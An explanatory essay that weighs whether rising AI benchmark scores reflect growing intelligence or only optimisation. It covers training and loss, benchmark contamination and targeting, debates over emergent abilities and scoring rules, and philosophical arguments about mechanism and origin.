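# Does Growing AI Capability Show Intelligence, or Only Optimisation?

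## The argument that growing capability is only optimisation

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score higher every year on almost every test that researchers set for them, and people who study the systems disagree about what the rise means. On the *artefact view*, the higher scores are no evidence of growing intelligence, because developers produced them through optimisation, a process that repeatedly changes something so that it scores better on a fixed measure. On the *competence view*, gains that last and spread across many fields are evidence of general competence, however they came about. Both sides can agree that the systems have capabilities, in the sense that they do given kinds of task to a given standard.

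The dispute mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it depends on how developers make them.

### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has its own number, and the model turns these numbers into probabilities through long chains of multiplications and additions. The result depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

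The weights start out random and the first probabilities are useless. Training improves them in a loop. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review by a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, illustrates the loop with an unfinished sentence: "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". Words like "deserved" or "expected" should get a high probability here, and "grapes" or "apocalypse" a very low one. A separate program, the optimiser, compares the model's output with the word that really came next and works out how to change each weight so that this word would have been more probable. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is

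loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

If the next word was "deserved" and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9. Once the adjustments have raised that probability to 50%, the loss is about 0.7. At each step, every weight w moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, from w to w − η × (∂loss/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. The loop runs over billions or trillions of examples, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the program, so whatever ability the model has at either comes from the weights the loop produced.

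Developers call this stage pre-training. It produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions badly. In post-training, developers therefore train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Human raters also choose the better of several responses, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This use of ratings is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs and adjusts the weights to favour the rewarded ones.

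In another form, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program can assign the reward. The model attempts a maths problem or writes some code, and the program compares the answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. This works only for verifiable tasks, those whose answers a machine can check exactly.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a post-training method, optimises correct answers to checkable questions. This is very nearly what an exam scores, and much closer to it than the text prediction that pre-training optimises. There is therefore more reason now than in 2020 to suspect that developers are training to the test.

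### How scores have risen

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known benchmark, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand experts, on subjects as different as Biblical Hebrew syllables and hummingbird tendons. They first tried each candidate question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the finished set, the best result of any model that could take both the picture and text questions. Less than two years later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

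The comparison is imperfect. Fable 5.2 could use tools, whereas o1 answered from a prompt alone, and the filtering lowered the early scores by design. These two factors seem unlikely to account for most of a 66-point rise. Phan and colleagues had expected fast progress, and they wrote in advance that high accuracy "would not alone suggest" artificial general intelligence, since the exam consists of closed questions with known answers.

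### The artefact view, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the artefact view runs as follows.

1. An optimiser selected the behaviour.
2. Where optimisation fully explains a behaviour, explaining it requires no appeal to intelligence.
3. The measured growth tracks the optimisation that developers applied, and does not track a general ability.

Therefore the growth is not evidence of growing intelligence.

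The main proponents of the argument that growing AI capability is only optimisation are Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, and Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, which just describes training. Premise 2 is easier to dispute because of the word "fully". An optimiser's selection of a behaviour explains why it is there, but not how the trained network produces it. Anyone who wants both explained will not accept that optimisation fully explains the behaviour.

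The conclusion is stronger than it looks, because evidence is a comparative matter. Growth in scores is evidence of growing intelligence if such growth is more probable when intelligence is growing than when it is not:

P(growth | intelligence is growing) > P(growth | intelligence is not growing).

Anyone who denies that the growth is evidence of intelligence has to claim that, with this much optimisation, the scores were about as likely to rise whether or not the systems were intelligent. Pointing to another possible explanation isn't enough. The claim of equal likelihood is very believable for some tests, for example where a developer trained the model on the answers, but much less so for others, so it matters a great deal which tests are meant.

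### Three versions that people run together

Three different claims go by the name of the artefact view, and it helps to give them names of their own.

On the *measurement version* of the argument, test scores rise while the capability they are meant to measure does not, or rises much less. One cause is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff, but much worse on later ones. Scores can also mislead without contamination. She describes a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

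To test the measurement version, researchers need questions that could not have been in the training data and variations that remove the accidental clue. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set of questions for this purpose. Each benchmark has to be judged separately, because a leak in one set of programming problems is little evidence about scores on problems written last week.

The *targeting version* holds that the growth is real but limited to what developers aimed at. Krakauer and colleagues write of "endless benchmark targeting", a worry related to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. New questions of the same kind can't test this version, because it predicts that a model trained on thousands of competition problems will solve new ones too. A test has to compare performance on tasks that developers trained for with performance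 on tasks they did not train for.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer some evidence of this sort in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and in their first trials expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This fits the targeting version, since verifiable tasks are the ones with automatic rewards. But the gap would also widen if performance on both kinds of task were rising, only faster on the verifiable ones. The targeting version requires performance on untargeted tasks to be flat or nearly flat, and one round of trials can't show whether it is.

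The two versions are easy to confuse because one finding can seem to support both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The scores may overstate how well the system does the tested tasks, or they may be accurate for those tasks while practical work consists of others. Testing the system on new items of the same kind would distinguish these explanations, because scores should drop if the first is right and hold if the second is.

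According to the *mechanism version*, the growth is real, however broad it may be, but intelligence does not produce it. Calculators have long beaten people at arithmetic, and Krakauer and colleagues would not call a calculator intelligent. Vannacci holds that the known mechanism, statistical optimisation of token prediction, is already enough to explain what language models do.

Proponents of the mechanism version already accept the benchmark scores, so no score can count against it. Assessing it takes an account of what intelligence requires, on which definitions differ, and evidence about what happens inside the models. Its proponents also differ on what evidence they want. Krakauer and colleagues want to see compact internal representations that a system uses to solve a broad range of problems, which researchers could in principle find or fail to find. Vannacci wants behaviour that the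 known mechanism cannot fully account for. It is hard to see what could meet that demand, because every output of a language model follows from its weights and its input (plus some random numbers).

The measurement and targeting versions both defend premise 3, while the mechanism version rests on premise 2 and does not need premise 3. The three cannot all be true of the same scores, because the measurement version implies that the growth did not happen and the other two require that it did. *Large Language Models and Emergence* contains material for each version: a report that some sudden jumps in ability disappear under a different scoring rule, the complaint about benchmark targeting, and the comparison with calculators. It is legitimate to use all three, since different benchmarks may well have different faults. But an answer to one version does not answer the others, and a critic who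 responds to every good result by moving to the next version is no longer making a claim about evidence.

### The competence view, premise by premise

The opposing argument has the same shape.

1. In people, we infer general competence from performance that lasts, spans many fields and holds up on new tests, and we do so without inspecting the brain.
2. Performance of that kind is equally good evidence in an AI system, whatever process produced it.
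3. The gains of AI systems do last, do spread across fields and do survive new tests.

Therefore the growth is evidence of growing general competence.

The main defences of the view that AI already has general intelligence are *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (Nature, 2026), which prompted Vannacci's letter, and the earlier *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (Noema, 2023).

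The two arguments conflict over premises 2 and 3 of the competence view. People who hold the measurement version deny that the gains survive new tests, and people who hold the targeting version deny that the gains spread. Both groups dispute premise 3, and more testing can settle those disagreements. People who hold the mechanism version dispute premise 2, which more testing of the same sort cannot settle.

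Premise 2 also faces a more ordinary difficulty. We can infer a lot about a person from a good exam result because of what we already know about people. Mitchell points out that when we test humans, we assume they have not memorised large parts of the internet. One skill also often predicts similar skills in people, but she argues that it does not in AI systems. Her example is a school problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

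Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well cope. But the example shows that premise 2 requires a link between the tested skill and related ones. The weaker that link, the less researchers can infer about competence from performance, and for AI systems they have to establish the link by testing the related skills too.

### Being intelligent and becoming more intelligent

Much of the published argument is about whether AI systems *are* intelligent, which is a separate question from whether they are *becoming more* intelligent. Evidence on one question is not necessarily evidence on the other.

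Chen and colleagues make a claim about how intelligent AI models are now. Erika Johnson, in an account for their university, reports that they grade the evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation through expert performance to revolutionary discoveries, and conclude that leading models already meet the first two. Someone could accept this and still think that last year's gains on a given benchmark came from narrow training, just as a student who is already clever can raise her exam mark by cramming without becoming cleverer.

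In Noema, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig liken the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that they call the first true general-purpose electronic computer. Today's computers far exceed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but if generality is something a machine either has or lacks, they are no more general than ENIAC was. On that view, the claim that AI systems have general intelligence does not support the claim that their general intelligence is growing.

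Models can also improve while remaining below the human level. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, for which Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote new items in 2024 to avoid contamination from training data. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but even the strongest, GPT-4, scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. If cognitive ability comes in degrees, as Keller and Eisenmann think, a system can improve a great deal before anyone would call it intelligent, and failing a task that people find easy does not show that it has stopped improving.

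## What "emergence" means, and whether sudden jumps are real

Even if ability comes in degrees, it need not grow evenly. In 2022 a group of researchers, many of them at Google, reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as developers made them larger, and called these abilities emergent. A year later another group showed that some of the jumps disappear under a different scoring rule. These findings do not establish that intelligence suddenly appeared in the models, or that every jump was an effect of scoring. They are hard to interpret partly because "emergence" has at least three meanings in this debate.

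### Three meanings of one word

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. "Larger" mostly means more weights and more computation in training. On a graph of score against size, the line stays flat at the level of random guessing, then rises steeply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part.

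Three-digit addition is a standard example. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

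Other researchers use "emergence" for any ability that developers did not specifically train for, however gradually it arrived. Krakauer and colleagues mention studies of such abilities in analogies and legal reasoning. This meaning is more relevant to the dispute than sudden jumps are, because an ability the developers did not aim for counts against the targeting version of the artefact view. But it is hard to show that an ability was not trained for, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contain. Krakauer and colleagues also suggest that so much text may have "programmed" a model for many tasks without anyone intending it.

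The third meaning is the oldest and comes from physics. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody can work out by extrapolating from a few particles. Krakauer and colleagues build their own definition on his. In this sense, a system shows emergence when its parts become organised so that a much shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. For instance, an engineer can predict the flow of water from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and adding the position and momentum of every molecule would not usefully improve the prediction.

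They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system goes through a rapid change, like freezing, into a differently organised state.
- The system compresses information internally and uses the compressed form.
- It finds a new set of building blocks for encoding regularities.
- What it acquires on one task helps it with others.

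Only the second condition involves suddenness. An ability could therefore be emergent in this structural sense despite arriving gradually, and a sudden arrival would not be enough to qualify it. Berti and colleagues use the structural standard in their survey and note that researchers have not yet checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against it.

### Why behaviour is not enough in systems that learn

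Krakauer and colleagues ask for more evidence of emergence in a language model than in a crystal, because they distinguish between two kinds of system.

In a *knowledge-out* system, complex behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Their example is quartz, which consists of silicon and oxygen atoms and is piezoelectric, meaning it produces a voltage under pressure. Nobody designed or selected the atoms for this. Since the parts are simple and all alike, the new property must come from their arrangement.

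Organisms, brains, economies and language models are *knowledge-in* systems, which take much of their complexity from their environment. Training adjusts each of a model's billions of weights individually, so its complex behaviour may have been built up piece by piece, without any new organisation of the parts. In the extreme case, a model could represent every regularity in its data separately, with no summary of any of them. It might give the same answers on a test as a model that had found a compact rule, and we would have to examine their internals to tell them apart.

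This is also why they are unconvinced by comparisons between jumps in test scores and the freezing of water. Freezing is controlled by temperature, which is a single number, while the "scale" on the horizontal axis of an emergence graph stands for a vast body of text, billions of interdependent weights, or both. They also point out that a computer program may fail completely until somebody adds its last control loop and then work perfectly, so a sharp jump can happen without emergence.

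Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Birds in a flock avoid crowding their neighbours, match their direction and stay near them, and these habits are products of evolution. Together, the birds avoid obstacles in a coordinated way that can be described simply at the level of the flock. Biologists can call this emergent because they know both the individual habits and the collective pattern.

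But brains are also on the list of knowledge-in systems, so if outward behaviour is not enough for language models, it should not be enough for people. Yet Krakauer and colleagues' own example of a successful high-level description of people is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. People worked that out by watching each other, long before anyone could record from a neuron. So behaviour can support the claim that a compact description *predicts* a system, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the system itself *uses* a compact representation, which is the claim they want internal evidence for.

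### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

The best-known challenge to the idea that abilities emerge in sudden jumps is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argues that most reported jumps result from researchers' choice of scoring rule.

The argument starts from a well-supported regularity: as models grow, the average loss per token falls smoothly. Suppose it falls as a power of the number of weights N,

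loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

The probability p that the model gives to the correct token is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a question has an answer of L tokens and that the scoring rule, called exact match, gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens, on the other hand, is L × (1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

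| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Measured by exact match alone, the models barely improve while p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and then their score goes from 3% to 90%. Counting wrong tokens shows the same models improving steadily throughout.

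Small tests make the effect worse. At p = 0.5 a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task at all. Researchers also tend to have few large models to plot, which leaves a gap in the graph where the curve is steepest.

Multiple-choice questions have a different problem, because a model usually gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on the question from 0 to 1, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 leaves the score at 0.

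Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They gave four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply and pairs of four-digit numbers to add. Scoring by exact match produced the familiar jumps for longer answers. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or change to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance, and that accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

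For other companies' models, they had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. On some tasks, the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice rule but not under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

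Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten digits correctly in a row had the same effect.

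The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. They don't show whether this happened in each reported case, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### What the first replies got right

Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this in their 2022 paper. They warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they found that the loss on six of their tasks improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance.

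Jason Wei gave a fuller reply in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that if you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use. Wei is right about what users need, but the usefulness of an answer doesn't settle the question Schaeffer and colleagues asked, which was whether the model had changed abruptly.

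Wei's other points are stronger. Scores on some tasks still jump when the scoring rule gives partial credit, and when models transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss curve bends sharply. He also knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could use smooth measures on small models to predict exact-match scores on large ones. The formula p^L reproduces the accuracy curve very well when p is known for each model, but predicting a jump requires knowing p on that particular task for a model that does not exist yet.

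Berti and colleagues also object to the tests themselves. The correct sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but, by their count, needs only one edit, so edit distance may reward answers that look right over good arithmetic. They also object that the graph with extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. This objection seems a little unfair, since p^L does predict a rise of that size. Berti and colleagues use "jump" to mean a large change in accuracy, while Schaeffer and colleagues use it to mean a large change that does not follow from smooth change underneath.

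A large change in accuracy can matter a great deal even if it follows from smooth change underneath. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reverses the same calculation to find how long a task a model can complete if each step succeeds with probability p. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Models with the last two values of p would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one could complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

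### Jumps at a level of training loss

A second group of replies still reported a jump, but at a certain pre-training loss rather than a certain model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same data and, during training, repeatedly tested them on twelve sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token.

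A model's size affected performance only through the loss, so a small model trained for long enough performed like a larger one with the same loss. On the two exams for which Du and colleagues also tried continuous measures, the improvement still began at the threshold, although the Brier score had started to fall earlier. They therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in much smaller models, which mostly learned to recall a sequence at about the same loss whatever their size.

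On this account, the loss, which the optimiser reduces, is a good guide to when abilities appear, even abilities that nobody was optimising for. Later work has limited this claim. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, got worse, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that loss does track capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, and that well-chosen scoring rules remove some of the irregularity but not all of it.

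The question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use pre-training loss as a common measure of progress. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. The typical probability assigned to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to about 47%, a modest change given how much more the later models can do.

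Part of that difference came from post-training, however. In a reply, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan pointed to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which The Rupture Brief reports have the same loss of about 0.904. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and o1 scores 142.5. The gap opened after pre-training, so a threshold in pre-training loss cannot explain it. This limits what we can infer about current models from the 2024 findings, since so much recent improvement has come from post-training.

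### Jumps that depend on chance

Nearly all the graphs in the early debate had one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 copies of a small model at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They then tested the copies on numbers longer than any in training.

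At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle the longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who had trained only one model at each size, and happened to get a failure followed by a success, would also have seen an abrupt jump. With other copies, the same experiment would have produced a nearly straight line.

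This partly supports each side. The copies that had learned the procedure remained distinct from those that had not when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, so the scoring rule had not created the gap. But the size at which a single graph jumps is largely a matter of chance, and some copies had succeeded at much smaller sizes. No copy succeeded below a certain minimum size, which was well below the size at which most did.

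Another of their experiments bears on what optimisation explains. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Every question in training fitted two rules equally well: the correct rule of English, which depends on sentence structure, and a cruder one that depends on word order. They then tested the models on new sentences for which the two rules gave different questions. Among the larger models, most copies followed the correct rule every time, and some followed the crude one every time. All the copies had the same training procedure and data, so the researchers had to test each copy to know which rule it had learned.

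*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked such changes in Pythia, a family of small open models saved at many points during training, with ten random seeds for each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for a long time, then rose sharply within a short interval. The rise came at different times for different seeds and, on average, earlier in larger models.

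They also found that the jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens, such as the previous one or the one that needed copying. To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This produced most of the improvement. It is broadly the kind of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, but the models had at most 410 million weights and the tasks were very simple. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see whether its abilities behave in the same way.

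Results for large populations of models look different. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang of two public collections, one of 1,186 models and one of 4,569. Across twelve benchmarks, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition of the kind Wei and colleagues describe, although the curves bent and sometimes went down. The broad index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, also rises steadily. Its leading score has grown in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

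These results do not contradict the experiments on small models. If each model acquires a skill suddenly but at a different time, the average over many models will rise smoothly. The same is true of an average over many skills.

### Whether it is all learning from examples

In a 2024 paper, Sheng Lu and colleagues made another sceptical argument, one that does not depend on the shape of any curve. They asked whether emergent abilities are "just in-context learning", a model's ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Most of the abilities on Wei's list were found in tests that included such examples.

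As Berti and colleagues summarise it, Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without the examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which needs memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions and good responses, improves performance in general but does not produce real reasoning.

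Berti and colleagues reply that models have improved enormously since then, citing high scores by OpenAI's o3 and others. These scores show that the results are old, but they do not refute the explanation, because the newer models had far more post-training and nobody had separated out its contribution to the scores.

If Lu and colleagues are right about the models they tested, dozens of apparently separate abilities come down to one, in-context learning. That would weaken the case for counting each ability as a separate surprise, but it's less clear that it helps the artefact view. The examples in a prompt may only help a model retrieve a task that was common in its training data, in which case the tests measured how much the data covered. But if a model can learn an unfamiliar task from three examples, it has a rather general ability, and calling that "just" in-context learning understates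 it.

### What the shape of a curve can show

Schaeffer and colleagues found that small models were getting better at arithmetic all along, even though they seemed to make no progress under exact match. This is nearly the opposite of the measurement version of the artefact view, on which scores rise while the capability does not, though the result is easy to mistake for support for that view. The "mirage" in their title refers to the suddenness of the improvement, and the largest GPT-3 model could still do most of its three-digit sums.

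A smooth curve does not show that intelligence is absent. Children's reasoning improves over years without obvious jumps, and we still call it reasoning. Under the structural definition, a new organisation can also form gradually.

A sudden jump in a model's score also doesn't show that the model is intelligent. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset parts of a small language model in 80 different ways and retrained it on news text mixed with questions from a four-option exam. Some copies ended up near 0% and others at 25% or more. Blind guessing gives 25%, and the copies near 0% scored below that because they had not learned to reply with one of the four options. A jump from 0% to 25% on that exam therefore mainly reflects learning the answer format.

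The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence either way. Growing intelligence and narrow training could each produce a smooth curve or a jagged one, depending on the scoring rule, the spacing of the models and the luck of the random seed. A jump is also defined by comparison with whatever smaller models developers happened to build. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) considers a world in which developers had built only large models. The models' abilities would be the same, but nobody could call them emergent in Wei's sense.

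## Whether being a product of optimisation rules out intelligence

Some sceptics' arguments do not depend on the shape of any capability curve, or even on the scores. The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) grants that language models have correctly solved some open mathematical problems, but still calls it a confusion to infer general intelligence from this. This position needs premise 2 of the artefact view, that where optimisation fully explains a behaviour, explaining it requires no appeal to intelligence.

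### Vannacci's asymmetry between people and models

Vannacci gives the clearest recent statement of that premise. He was answering Chen and colleagues' case for human-level AI, which treats people and language models as two black boxes and judges both by their outputs. He calls this symmetry "fictitious". He argues that the human mind is a natural phenomenon, the one from which we get the concept of intelligence, and that nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour. When we call people intelligent, in his view, no rival explanation of what they do is available, and none is needed. Engineers, however, built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He admits that the steps behind a particular output are hard to retrace, but he thinks the principle explains enough.

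This asymmetry depends partly on our ignorance of the brain. If neuroscientists could derive everything a woman says from the state of her neurons, they would have a sufficient explanation of her behaviour that didn't mention intelligence. By Vannacci's principle, we would then have to stop inferring that she is intelligent. Hardly anyone would accept that, and we would say instead that the neuroscientists had discovered how her intelligence works.

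Vannacci could reply that human intelligence sets the standard, so people count as intelligent without having to pass a test. That seems fair, but then the known mechanism no longer supports the argument. The argument depends instead on whether models resemble people in the relevant ways, and we have to study the models to find out.

The word "fully" in premise 2 is a problem here too, because we can know the principle without knowing how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first is good at naming pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg.

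*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports experiments in which models' responses to a failure changed with how rare the failure was and how the researchers asked about it. Three differently trained models showed different patterns. All three predict tokens, but nobody could have derived these patterns from that fact.

The underlying mistake is concluding that a system can't have or model a mental capacity because we can also describe its operations as statistics or linear algebra. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Their objection shows that Vannacci's explanation is incomplete, but the complete one may still not involve intelligence. For example, the baseball model may just store a list of pitchers.

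### How a trait arose and how it works

Biologists have long separated the question of how a behaviour works from the question of why it evolved. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had flown south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a cold front arrived that night. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so natural selection favoured those that left. Both answers are correct, and neither replaces the other. Two years later Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions, which were how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and how it evolved.

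Natural selection produced the leaf insect's camouflage and also the human brain. The insect does not need to think in order to look like a leaf, whereas thinking is much of what a human brain does. So "selection produced this" can't tell us whether a thing thinks, and neither can "training produced this". We can put the point as a claim about probabilities:

P(intelligent | how it works, how it arose) = P(intelligent | how it works).

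Once we know how a system works, its history should not change our estimate.

Some philosophers would make an exception for properties that depend on history, such as what a thing is *for*. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber are among them, and they argue that the history of language models makes them more than token predictors. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adjusting it for children. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water and, as far as anyone can tell, never reworked the basic product as a lubricant, so on this view it is not a lubricant, however many people use it as one. Language models are held to resemble Play-Doh because developers adjust them after pre-training to answer questions and give advice.

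This is a reasonable account of function, but it has little to do with ability. For example, WD-40 can lubricate a hinge well whatever it was made for.

### Why the origin still counts as evidence

We usually do not know how a trained model works, so its training history is evidence about its workings. The artefact view's best reply relies on this evidence. An optimiser responds only to the score. If several kinds of solution would raise the score, training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to reach, and a shortcut is often easier to reach than a general ability, as with the skin-lesion network that relied on rulers. Natural selection has a similar record. Biologists have described well over a million animal species, and only humans do algebra.

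On this reply, the origin doesn't rule out general ability but lowers the odds of it. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what that means for test scores:

odds after seeing the scores = odds before × P(scores | general ability) / P(scores | no general ability).

Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a system has general ability, because it was produced by optimisation. Its scores would have to be 1,000 times more probable with general ability than without it to make the odds even. The sceptic can therefore consistently accept that good scores are evidence and still find them insufficient.

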